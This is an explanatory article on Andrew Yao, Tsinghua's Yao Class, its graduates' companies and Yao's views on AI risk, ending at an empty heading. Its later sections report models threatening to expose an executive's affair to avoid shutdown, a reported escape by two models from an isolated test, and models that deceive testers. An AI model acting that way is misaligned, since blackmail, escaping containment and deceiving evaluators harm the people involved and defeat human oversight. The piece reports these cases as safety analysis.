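# Tsinghua's Yao Class and Andrew Yao's role in Chinese AI safety

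## Who Andrew Yao is and how the Yao Class works

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, born in 1946) is a Chinese theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2005 he founded the Yao Class (姚班), an undergraduate programme that takes a few dozen of China's strongest young mathematicians and programmers each year. The South China Morning Post reported in *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* that start-ups founded by his former students were worth more than US$12 billion at their peak. Other graduates teach at leading universities in China and the United States. Yao, who taught many of the people who build AI, has also become one of the most outspoken Chinese scientists on its catastrophic risks.

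### From physics to Tsinghua

Yao earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972 and another in computer science at the University of Illinois in 1975. He then taught at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, returned to Stanford, and was a professor at Princeton from 1986 to 2004, according to the Kyoto Prize's profile, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. His field was the theory of computation, the study of what computers can work out and what resources they need to do it. In 1979 he introduced communication complexity, which measures how much information two people must exchange to solve a problem together. A few years later, he and Danny Dolev proposed what became a standard model for judging whether a scheme built on public-key encryption is secure against an attacker with access to the communication line. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its Turing Award for 2000, citing his work on communication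 complexity, cryptography and pseudorandom numbers (computer-generated numbers that pass for random). Tsinghua University reposted the award notice as *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins* (2001).

In 2004 Yao left his post at Princeton for a full-time one at Tsinghua. The physicist Chen Ning Yang, a Nobel laureate who had settled in Beijing the year before, persuaded him to move, according to the Chinese news report *95岁诺奖得主弃美国籍,还劝回两位大师!* (Huanqiu, 2017).

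Yao was a US citizen when he moved, and biographies commonly date his change of citizenship to 2015. The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced only in February 2017 that Yang and Yao had given up foreign citizenship, become Chinese citizens and moved from its foreign to its full membership. The academy's *Nobel laureate, Turing Award Winner Become Chinese Citizens* (2017) doesn't give a date for the change itself. An IRS list, *Quarterly Publication of Individuals, Who Have Chosen To Expatriate* (2015), is better evidence. It includes Yao among people losing US citizenship whose cases were reported to the IRS in the three months to 30 September 2015. Yang is on the same list and has dated his own renunciation to 1 April of that year, so cases can be reported some months after the renunciation. Yao therefore probably lost his US citizenship in 2015. The date he became a Chinese citizen is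 harder to establish, but it was before the end of 2016, when Huanqiu reported that both men applied for full membership of the academy.

### The millionaires' problem

One of Yao's best-known results solves a puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. This is easy if each can tell a trusted friend how much they have. *Protocols for Secure Computations*, Yao's 1982 conference paper, showed how they can find out without the friend's help.

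Suppose Alice has 5 million and Bob has 8 million, and both know that each fortune is a whole number of millions from 1 to 10. Alice has published a scrambling function that anyone can apply but only she can undo.

1. Bob picks a large random number x and scrambles it with Alice's function. Call the result k. Because he has 8 million, he sends Alice the number k − 7.
2. Alice takes the ten consecutive numbers that begin with the one she received, and unscrambles each. The eighth of them is k, so her eighth result is x. She has no way of knowing that, because all ten results look equally random to her.
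3. Alice divides each result by a prime number and keeps the remainders, choosing the prime so that no two remainders lie too close together. Because she has 5 million, she leaves the first five remainders alone and adds one to each of the other five. She sends Bob the prime and the ten numbers.
4. Bob looks only at the eighth number. He knows x, so he knows what the remainder ought to be. It is one too high, which means that Alice has less than 8 million. He tells her that he is the richer.

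Alice now knows from the answer and her own bank balance that Bob has more than 5 million, and Bob likewise knows that Alice has less than 8 million. Bob cannot interpret the other nine numbers because he does not know what the remainders were before Alice altered some of them.

To turn this informal argument into a proof, Yao had to define "learning nothing else". G is the set of fortunes that Bob might have, given the answer and Alice's own wealth; in the example it is {6, 7, 8, 9, 10}. If Alice first thought every fortune equally likely, then knowing only the answer, she should give each of those five a probability of 1/5. Yao required that after the exchange her probability for each member of G be (1/|G|)(1 + O(ε)), where ε is an error that the designer can make as small as desired. Any further calculation she does must leave this unchanged with probability at least 1 − δ. The same must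 hold for Bob, who should give each of Alice's seven possible fortunes a probability of 1/7. Yao then proved that for any ε and δ above zero, and any yes-or-no question about two private numbers, some protocol meets these requirements.

Yao listed the assumptions his proof depends on. He treated the scrambling function as a random draw from all the one-to-one functions on numbers of a given length. He also capped how many times Alice and Bob can apply or undo such functions. Without the cap, the guarantee fails because Bob could scramble random numbers until he hit, say, the sixth number on Alice's list. He could then check whether she had altered it, which would tell him whether she has at least 6 million.

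The basic theorem also assumes that both parties follow the steps, but Bob could lie at the end. Yao dealt with this in a separate theorem, which lets the designer make the chance of undetected cheating as small as they like, though no protocol can stop Alice from acting throughout as if she had a different fortune. In the mid-1980s Yao presented a general protocol for two parties, and much later work builds on it. Lindell and Pinkas noted in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation* that this protocol is secure only against people who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should. They had to extend it to cover people who break the rules.

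Privacy can also require far more communication. Yao proved that for a randomly chosen yes-or-no function of two n-bit numbers, any private protocol must exchange more than 2^(n/2) bits once n is large. If the numbers could be revealed, n bits would be enough.

Yao's theorem gives a guarantee against every attack that fits its model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while testing shows only that the attacks somebody tried did not work. The theorem doesn't cover anything outside the model. Yao's later argument about AI safety rests on the hope of getting the same sort of guarantee for AI systems.

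### The institutions, in order

Yao came to Beijing intending to build a research group in theory, starting with postgraduates. He soon decided that he had to begin with undergraduates, as he recalled in an interview with the University of Macau. In its timeline of Yao's institute, Tsinghua University dates the founding of the class to 2005, when the programme carried both Microsoft's and Tsinghua's names, and the first enrolment to 2006. The earliest graduates finished in 2008, so they must have started at Tsinghua before the class existed and transferred into it.

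An Institute for Theoretical Computer Science followed on 29 March 2007, according to a University of Macau biography, and housed the class in those years. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which runs the class today, opened in 2011, about six years after the class began. Yao has led IIIS from the start.

In 2019 Yao added a sister programme in artificial intelligence, the Zhi Class (智班). A quantum information class followed in 2021. Tsinghua merged both with the original Yao Class in 2022 and kept the name "Yao Class", so the term covers more people after that year than before. Yao also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that dates from 2020, and in April 2024 he became dean of Tsinghua's new College of AI.

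By 2011 the Yao Class was a pilot class within the Tsinghua Xuetang Talents Program, the university's track for its top students, according to Tsinghua University's *Yao Class Hosts Open Day* (2011). The Zhi Class and the quantum class also carried the Xuetang label.

### Getting in

Students can enter the Yao Class from school or after they enroll at Tsinghua. Tsinghua University's *2023年清华大学计算机科学实验班（姚班）选拔方案* sets out the 2023 procedure for school applicants. They had to be registered for the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, with physics among their subjects where the province offered a choice. They applied online, a panel of experts reviewed their applications, and those who passed the review took a test set by Tsinghua. Students who succeeded in the test still had to get into the university, either on a gaokao score or through direct admission, which lets universities take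 a small number of students without one. The application and the test were free.

Olympiads, the international and national competitions for school pupils in mathematics, physics and programming, matter a good deal in admission. The twenty students who already had places when term began in 2011 came from the winter camp for the mathematical olympiad, Tsinghua's independent enrolment and the top of the gaokao lists (Tsinghua University, *Yao Class Welcomes Freshmen*, 2011). By 2018 the class took about 30 students a year, most of them olympiad gold medallists or top first-year students (Tsinghua University, *Conditions for Student Enrollment 2018*, 2018).

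The campus route is the "second selection" (二次招生), in which first-year students from other departments apply to transfer. In 2014 more than 150 applied, and Yao led the interviews, according to Tsinghua University's *Yao Class Welcomes Freshman 2014* (2014). The class admitted 30 students in all that year. If the split was similar to that of 2011, the transfer applicants were competing for about ten places.

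### Four years in the class

Students spend the first two years on foundations and the last two on a specialism. The 2023 degree plan, Tsinghua University's *计算机科学与技术专业（计算机科学实验班）本科培养方案*, requires 151 credits: 47 in general education, 69 in the subject and 35 in practical work. The compulsory foundation courses include two terms of calculus, linear algebra and abstract algebra. Many computer science degrees leave out abstract algebra. All the core specialist courses are in English. Yao designed the curriculum and teaches part of it; in 2018 he taught six courses.

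Each student has a mentor from the first year and starts research with that mentor's guidance, according to Tsinghua University's guide for applicants, *清华大学 2022 年“姚班”“智班”“量信班”报考指南* (2022). Students spend a term abroad in their third year, and this exchange programme has grown. In 2018 Tsinghua listed twelve exchange places a year under its joint programmes (four each at MIT and Michigan, two each at Aarhus and Waterloo), besides visits elsewhere for top students. By 2022 it said that every third-year student spent a term at a foreign university, and the 2024 guide, *2024 年清华学堂计算机科学实验班（姚班）报考指南* (2024), includes full funding for the term. Students spend the whole fourth year on research, at Tsinghua or at places such as Princeton, MIT, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and Google.

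Since August 2022, students have chosen among three tracks: computer science, artificial intelligence and quantum information. The AI track continues the former Zhi Class. Yao wrote a course on the mathematics of AI for that class, and its older students worked on projects that combined AI with another discipline and did internships in industry.

Tsinghua University reported 495 graduates from 15 cohorts in its 2022 guide and 587 from 16 cohorts as of December 2023. The extra cohort added 92 people, roughly three times the 2014 intake. The university probably included Zhi Class graduates in the later total, since the first Zhi Class students entered in 2019 and would have finished in 2023. The institute's home page lists a lower figure, "360+" undergraduates trained, which the university does not explain and which looks out of date.

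### Does the selection work?

Tsinghua runs such a class because of an old Chinese principle that teaching should fit the student's aptitude (因材施教). A student who has already won an olympiad medal in programming may gain little from an ordinary first-year course. Thirty such students, taught together at a pace they can manage and each given a mentor, can be doing research by the time others finish their foundations. The output fits this account. By Tsinghua's count, students had written 485 recorded papers as undergraduates by December 2023, and had been corresponding or main authors on 376 of them. At least 36 graduates held academic posts, nearly twenty of them at Chinese universities. They made up about 6% of all graduates, though the recent cohorts had not had time to finish a doctorate.

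These numbers can't distinguish the effect of the class from the ability its students already had. People who win international medals at 17 tend to do well wherever they study. A fairer test would also track the first-year students who applied on campus and just missed a place, but Tsinghua's figures don't include them.

For years, elite Chinese universities picked part of their intake through independent admissions, a scheme meant for pupils with exceptional talent in one field who might do less well across the gaokao's broad range of subjects. About 38% of applicants to the scheme would have got into their universities on their gaokao results alone, according to survey data in Sixth Tone's *Independent Admissions and the Challenge of 'Gaokao' Reform*, and the students admitted through it did not do much better in their chosen field than those admitted by examination. This is some evidence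 against the idea that special selection reliably finds hidden talent. It is weaker evidence against the Yao Class, which also teaches its students differently, whereas independent admissions changed only who was admitted.

Critics worry more about what selection of this kind does to schools. The clearest case is in mathematics, where Shing-Tung Yau (丘成桐, a different surname from Yao's), a Fields medallist, runs a separate elite programme at Tsinghua. It takes about 100 secondary school pupils a year without the gaokao, China Daily reported in January 2026. Businesses have started selling expensive preparation for it, much of it competition mathematics, according to Caixin Global's *Tsinghua Program Shows the Challenges of Nurturing World-Class Mathematicians* (2025). Yau objects that such training often leaves pupils with a narrow understanding of the subject. Some parents also described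 olympiad-style entrance tests for the school classes named after him, although he discourages such tests. The Yao Class recruits openly through olympiads, so the incentive to cram for competitions is, if anything, more direct there. The second selection weakens that incentive a little because students who never competed can also get in.

A further caution comes from the "youth class" that the University of Science and Technology of China opened in 1978 for 21 prodigies with an average age of 14. By the mid-1980s a dozen more universities, including Tsinghua, had permission to open their own, but most had abandoned the classes by the end of the century. Chongqing Morning Post's *“少年班”前世今生* (2025) lists the reasons as too much public attention, uneven intakes and limits on the students' psychological development. The Yao Class avoids sending children to university by recruiting students at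 the normal point of entry, but it still attracts public attention.

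## What Yao Class graduates have built

The best-documented companies that Yao Class graduates helped found are Megvii, which makes face-recognition software, and Pony.ai, which runs driverless taxis. American regulators have acted against both, for different reasons. Other graduates went into research, some of them in the United States.

### Megvii

Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu met in the Yao Class and founded Megvii in Beijing in October 2011, a few months after graduating. Cortese's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus* traces the idea to Yin's internship at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, where he worked on facial recognition from his second year. Yin entered Tsinghua in 2006 to study automation, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), so he probably joined the class through the second selection. Megvii has made use of its connection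 with Yao, describing its founders as his former students in a press release announcing a conference, to which Yao sent congratulations.

Megvii launched its main product, Face++, in 2012 as an online service that other companies could build into their own apps. Face-recognition software finds the face in a picture, turns it into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to another one. A bank can use it to check a customer's face against the photo on an identity card, while a surveillance system can use it to identify someone by comparing their face with a whole database. Both uses rely on much the same technology, so one company can sell to both kinds of customer.

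The first clients included Meitu, a photo-editing app, and Jiayuan, a dating site that wanted to verify its members. The larger market turned out to be in security, finance and smartphones. MIT Technology Review's *35 Innovators Under 35* reported in its entry on Yin that by 2018 Chinese subways and railway stations were using face recognition to speed up screening. Megvii's revenue more than tripled in the first half of 2019, to 949 million yuan, and in August it applied to list in Hong Kong.

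On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megvii and 27 other Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Exports of American technology to organisations on the list need a licence. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security linked all 28 to human rights abuses in China's campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The bureau said that the police bodies were engaging in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities.

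An organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in such activities or may become involved. But the bureau published no facts specific to Megvii. A committee of several government departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Once a company is listed, the bureau refuses licences for most goods by default.

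Megvii replied that there were "no grounds" for the decision. It told Elegant (2019), in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*, that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. Caixin's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019) reports that the company also accused Washington of acting "without any evidence". The revenue figures don't fully answer the charge, because software sold elsewhere in China could also pick out Uyghurs.

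An earlier accusation against Megvii had turned out to be wrong. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that a police app in Xinjiang used Face++ to match faces with identity photos. Megvii objected that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch then found that the code did not work and published a correction on its *Corrections* page.

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021) later made a more specific accusation, that Megvii had created software that could recognise a person as Uyghur and automatically alert the authorities. The announcement didn't cite its evidence, but a year earlier the research firm IPVM and the Washington Post had published a 2018 Huawei document describing a test of Megvii software with a "Uyghur alarm". Megvii said it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. The document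 is good evidence that the two companies tested such a function, but much weaker evidence that police ever used it. The Treasury also barred Americans from buying or selling Megvii's publicly traded securities. Megvii had no listed shares at the time, so the ban mainly affected its hopes of listing.

Megvii's plan to list in Hong Kong collapsed after the Entity List decision. The company then applied in Shanghai, where it passed the exchange's review in September 2021 but withdrew in November 2024 after waiting 38 months for registration. The American measures can't fully explain these failures, because SenseTime, a rival added to the Entity List on the same day, listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. Megvii was also losing money (2.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2020), and investors turned from face recognition to large language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

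Megvii was still operating in July 2026, when its chairman and chief executive, Zhao Kang, presented its new products at a conference in Zhengzhou, according to 环球网's *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (2026). The title of a TMTPost column published that month, *旷视科技就这么没了* (roughly "Megvii is gone, just like that"), is an exaggeration. The company now sells AI agents that monitor dangerous work on industrial sites and inspect factory goods for defects, and it has adapted its software to chips from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer. An unnamed insider expected it to make its first profit in 2026, according to 新浪财经's *旷视聚焦“物理空间运营”，智能体成为AI应用落地新引擎* (2026), but that article reads like publicity and includes no accounts.

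Yin left Megvii in late 2024. He chairs Qianli Technology, a developer of driving systems with links to the carmaker Geely. Since January 2026 he has also chaired StepFun, a language-model company that had just raised more than 5 billion yuan when he took the role. Tang founded the robotics company Dexmal in March 2025. According to the TMTPost column, it has raised nearly 1.2 billion yuan, and in June 2026 it bought Atomix, the logistics-robot business that Tang had separated from Megvii. Yang's position is less clear. The column variously describes him as working in Qianli's driving business, working in logistics automation and being out of public view.

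### Pony.ai

Lou Tiancheng was among the first students of the class. He stayed at Tsinghua for a doctorate under Yao, became famous as a competitive programmer, and worked on self-driving cars at Google and Baidu. In 2016 he and Peng Jun, another former Baidu engineer, founded Pony.ai. Peng is chief executive and Lou is chief technology officer. 杨 (2026) calls both men founders in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*.

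Early press coverage named Yao as an adviser to Pony AI. The company's quarterly filing in Hong Kong, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), lists seven directors, including Lou but not Yao. Yao was therefore not on the board in November 2026, though he may have advised the company without being a director.

Pony.ai tested its cars in California as well as China. On 28 October 2021 one of its ten Hyundai Kona test cars turned right in Fremont and hit a lane divider and a street sign. AI Business' *Pony.ai recalls autonomous driving software* reported that the car had no safety driver. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless testing.

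A safety check misfired and caused the crash. The software compared where the car believed it was with other evidence of its position, and in very rare circumstances it could wrongly report a mismatch, according to the company's explanation, reported by Rocking Robots. The driving system then shut itself down while the car was moving. The car crashed less than 2.5 seconds later, according to The Robot Report. Shutting down makes sense in a car with a safety driver, who can take control and might have had time to steer. In Fremont it was dangerous because there was nobody to take over.

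The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety, told Pony.ai that it considered the software defective and asked for a recall. The company agreed in March 2022. Reuters' *Startup Pony.ai agrees to automated driving software recall* (2022) reported that the regulator called it the first recall of an automated driving system. The recall entry, *Pony.ai*, covers three vehicles, all of which the company had already repaired with new code. Later that month the regulator began reviewing whether Pony.ai's crash reports had been timely and accurate, according to Claims Journal (2022).

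In May 2022 California also revoked Pony.ai's other permit, for testing with safety drivers on board. The department found that the company had failed to monitor those drivers' driving records, a problem unrelated to its software.

Pony.ai's business has since grown mostly in China. It listed on Nasdaq in 2024 and in Hong Kong in 2025. On 30 September 2026 it had 2,768 robotaxis and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its connected service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres. In September it began fully driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb, Croatia. Robotaxis brought in less than a tenth of its revenue in 2024, far less than trucks, but about 40% of its $44.6 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

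The company's operating loss in that quarter was still $68.7 million, almost the same as a year before. Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) also points out that much of the growth comes from selling vehicles to partners, who then run them. Product sales rose 124.5% in the first nine months of 2026, and service sales rose 66%. If partners don't order again, the licence fees that should follow those sales will stop growing too.

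The cars' current safety is harder to judge. Pony.ai announced in August 2026 that they had covered 100 million kilometres, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Global Autonomous Driving Mileage Tops 100 Million Kilometers* (2026), but this total combines testing with commercial service. The company's insurance premiums are better evidence, because insurers lose money if they underestimate accidents. The premium for its newest robotaxis fell 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, although a large fleet can also bargain for a discount. A published rate of crashes per kilometre, broken down by severity, would be more useful than either number.

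In October 2026, a passenger's hand got caught in a Pony.ai vehicle in Shenzhen, causing minor injuries. A driver in an ordinary taxi might have noticed the hand. Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that police reviewed the video and classed the incident as an accident rather than a traffic collision, while the company blamed passenger error.

### Research careers

Ma Tengyu earned his doctorate at Princeton and joined the faculty at Stanford. He works on the theory of deep learning, which tries to explain why training succeeds when the mathematics suggests it could easily fail. In *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016), he, Rong Ge and Jason Lee studied how to fill in the gaps in a large table, such as film ratings, from a few known entries. The usual method starts with a guess and improves it in small steps, so in principle it can get stuck at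 an answer that is far from the best but that no small step improves. They proved that for symmetric tables of a certain type, with enough known entries, any answer that no small step improves is the best possible. Ma later founded Voyage AI, which makes models that help software find relevant documents. The database company MongoDB bought it in February 2025.

Chen Danqi, who joined Princeton's faculty in 2019 after a doctorate at Stanford, helped develop that kind of search. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which she wrote with Vladimir Karpukhin and others, trained two networks, one to turn questions into lists of numbers and one to do the same for passages of text, so that a question's numbers would be close to those of passages that answer it. This lets the search find passages that don't share the question's words. On most of the paper's tests, the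 method put a passage containing the answer in its top twenty results 9 to 19 percentage points more often than a strong keyword search did.

Wu Yi earned a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, later a co-convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and then joined OpenAI. There he worked on a 2019 experiment in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek over hundreds of millions of rounds. Hiders scored for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, with no reward for using the objects in the room. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulation's physics allowed but the researchers had not expected. Wu returned to Tsinghua in 2020 as an assistant professor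 at IIIS.

Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), whom Tencent named chief AI scientist in December 2025, is also a Yao Class graduate. He earned his doctorate at Princeton under Karthik Narasimhan and worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. His best-known paper, *ReAct* (2022), had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a web search, using the result of each action to plan the next. In a text-based game of household tasks, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods that learned from far more examples. Another AI researcher whose name is romanized as Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇) studied physics at Tsinghua and went on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

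### Graduates' companies and staff companies

Hu Yuanming, who finished the class in 2017, created the Taichi programming language while at MIT. It lets programmers simulate materials such as snow and water in short, readable code, which it converts to run fast on graphics chips. In 2021 he co-founded Taichi Graphics to build products on the language, and he later turned to Meshy, a tool that generates 3D models from text or pictures. Staff at Yao's institute, IIIS, have also started several robotics companies. Chen Jianyu founded RobotEra in 2023, Zhao Hang and Xu Huazhe co-founded Galaxea the same year, and Gao Yang co-founded Spirit AI in 2024. All four joined IIIS as teachers after doctorates in the United States, and none studied in the Yao Class. Their companies are evidence of Yao's ability to recruit, whereas Tang's Dexmal is the work of a graduate.

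### Where the talent goes

Critics in China have long complained that Tsinghua trains its best students for American universities and companies. Ma and Chen fit that description. Defenders of the class can point to Megvii and Pony.ai, and to people like Wu who went abroad and came back.

Tsinghua's own figures give the defenders some support. About half of the graduates it counted in academic posts were in China, despite the strong pull of American universities. But academics are a small minority of graduates, and the university's totals don't show where the much larger group in industry works.

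Studies of Chinese AI researchers in general have larger samples. For *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), the think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those it ranked in the top fifth of the field, the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Yet few Chinese researchers already in the United States seem to have left. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were.

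Both findings can be true if China is gaining mainly from younger people who never leave. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, fits this pattern. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China.

Yao Class graduates may differ from both groups, since the programme sends its students abroad for a term and many go on to American doctorates. Any count of them also depends heavily on the year it is taken. A 2019 survey would have counted Wu, who was at OpenAI, and Yao Shunyu, who was on his way to Princeton, as losses to China.

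## What Yao argues about AI risk and what Yao has signed

Yao's own public comments on AI risk are brief and mostly technical. The detailed policy demands associated with him come from texts he signed with others, especially the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that he helped start in 2023.

### Yao's own case

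On 4 July 2024 Yao gave a keynote in Shanghai on research in AI safety governance, at a forum where a UN under-secretary-general and policy staff from Huawei and Alibaba also spoke. Tsinghua University's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) reports that he listed informational, physical and biological risks from advanced models, and then existential ones. As a present-day example, he said that large models tend to memorise private data and that research on protecting it was still at an early stage. Elsewhere at the conference he said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage, a figure best read as emphasis. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reported that he also credited Alan Turing with the view that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have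 enough computing power.

By June 2025 he was more specific, warning that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) from MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. The usual argument for expecting deception is that a model pursuing a goal has a reason to deceive anyone who would otherwise stop it, and that a more capable model is better at noticing that reason and acting on it.

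Yao's example was a model that threatened a manager to avoid being shut down. It closely resembles an experiment that Anthropic published that month, in which models read an invented company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Many threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the result is good evidence that models can behave like this but a poor guide to how often they would. The experiment does not support a claim as strong as Yao's "will".

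In July 2025, Yao told Jin that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will put every possible list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody has written down exactly what it should do in every situation.

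Yao made these points on separate occasions, but they support one another. Engineers usually test machines they can't fully predict. A model that can deceive may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, so good results become less reassuring as models become more capable. A proof like the one for the millionaires' protocol would not have this weakness.

In the 2024 keynote, Yao named two possible remedies, "Beneficial AGI" and "Provably Safe AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of Beneficial AGI. In his version, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are. It therefore has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, since their wish to switch it off is evidence that it has misunderstood them.

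The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued for provably safe AI, in which a system must come with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety requirement. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but a short, simple program can check it, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it. Writing the requirement is harder. In his millionaires' problem, Yao could define exactly what the two millionaires were allowed to learn about each other, but nobody has a definition of "harm" that is nearly as exact.

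### The argument from mathematical limits

On 19 July 2026 Yao lectured in Shanghai on the power and limits of AI. He argued that AI is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, however much data it learns from, and that it can't solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. His example was the halting problem, according to 胡 (2026) in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*. The problem is to find a single program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist.

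Yao added two examples from security. The first, ElGamal, is a method of public-key encryption. The recipient picks a secret number x and publishes g^x, where g is a public number and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The sender picks a random y, then sends g^y along with the message multiplied by g^(xy). The recipient can work out g^(xy) and divide by it to recover the message. An eavesdropper has seen g^x and g^y, but as far as anyone knows can't tell g^(xy) from a random number in any reasonable time. The second, quantum key distribution, relies on physics. Two people agree on a key by exchanging particles of light, and anyone who measures the particles in transit disturbs them and can be caught. Yao said that no attack by computer alone, AI included, could break either method. He argued that understanding such limits is essential for keeping AI safe and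 controllable.

The limits are real, but they offer less protection than this suggests. An AI system doesn't need to solve the halting problem to outwit people, who can't solve it either. The theorem is a bigger obstacle for whoever has to check the system. If an inspector had a method for telling whether any given program would ever do some forbidden thing, they could take a harmless program, add an instruction to do the forbidden thing as soon as it finishes, and use the method to learn whether the original program ever finishes. Turing proved that no method can do that in every case, so no test can correctly vet every possible AI system. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with the proof in mind, so provably safe AI remains a reasonable research goal.

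The encryption examples depend on assumptions. Nobody has proved that the eavesdropper's problem in ElGamal is hard, only that breaking the scheme would mean solving it. Attackers can also bypass good encryption by taking over the computer where somebody reads the message. Three months before the lecture, Yao had signed a statement that frontier AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to China News Service, OpenAI acknowledged in the month of the lecture that two of its models had broken out of an isolated internal test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

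Yao also predicted major progress within five to ten years in "quantum AI", which would learn on quantum computers and exceed the limits of present machines. It would not escape the halting problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though very slowly. But it could break ElGamal, because a large quantum computer could quickly recover x from g^x, as Peter Shor showed in 1994.

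Cryptography can still help with AI safety. For example, a laboratory could use it to stop a model from forging a human's approval, though it can't stop the model from persuading the human to approve.

### The first dialogues and the red lines

Yao convened the first IDAIS meeting with Russell, Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, who is now at Tsinghua. IDAIS lists Yao as a signatory of the first four statements. His institute confirms his fifth signature in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatures show that Yao accepted the texts, but not which parts he wrote or cared about most.

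The scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. They warned that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. They also proposed red lines that, if a system crossed them, would require its operators to shut down every copy immediately. The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In the announcement, Yao himself made a milder call to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI."

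The signatories' most expensive demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said in July 2024 that only 1% of the world's resources went into alignment or safety. If that is even roughly right, they were asking for a very large increase.

The Oxford statement left the red lines blank. At the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, the scientists filled in five, which they described as a partial list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets them out:

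- **Self-copying and self-improvement.** An AI system should be unable to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The same goes for building new systems that match or exceed its own abilities.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
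- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other lines.

The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Each country would bring its rules up to a global standard, international auditors would check those rules, and countries that didn't meet the standard would lose access to global markets. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

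### Can anyone enforce a red line?

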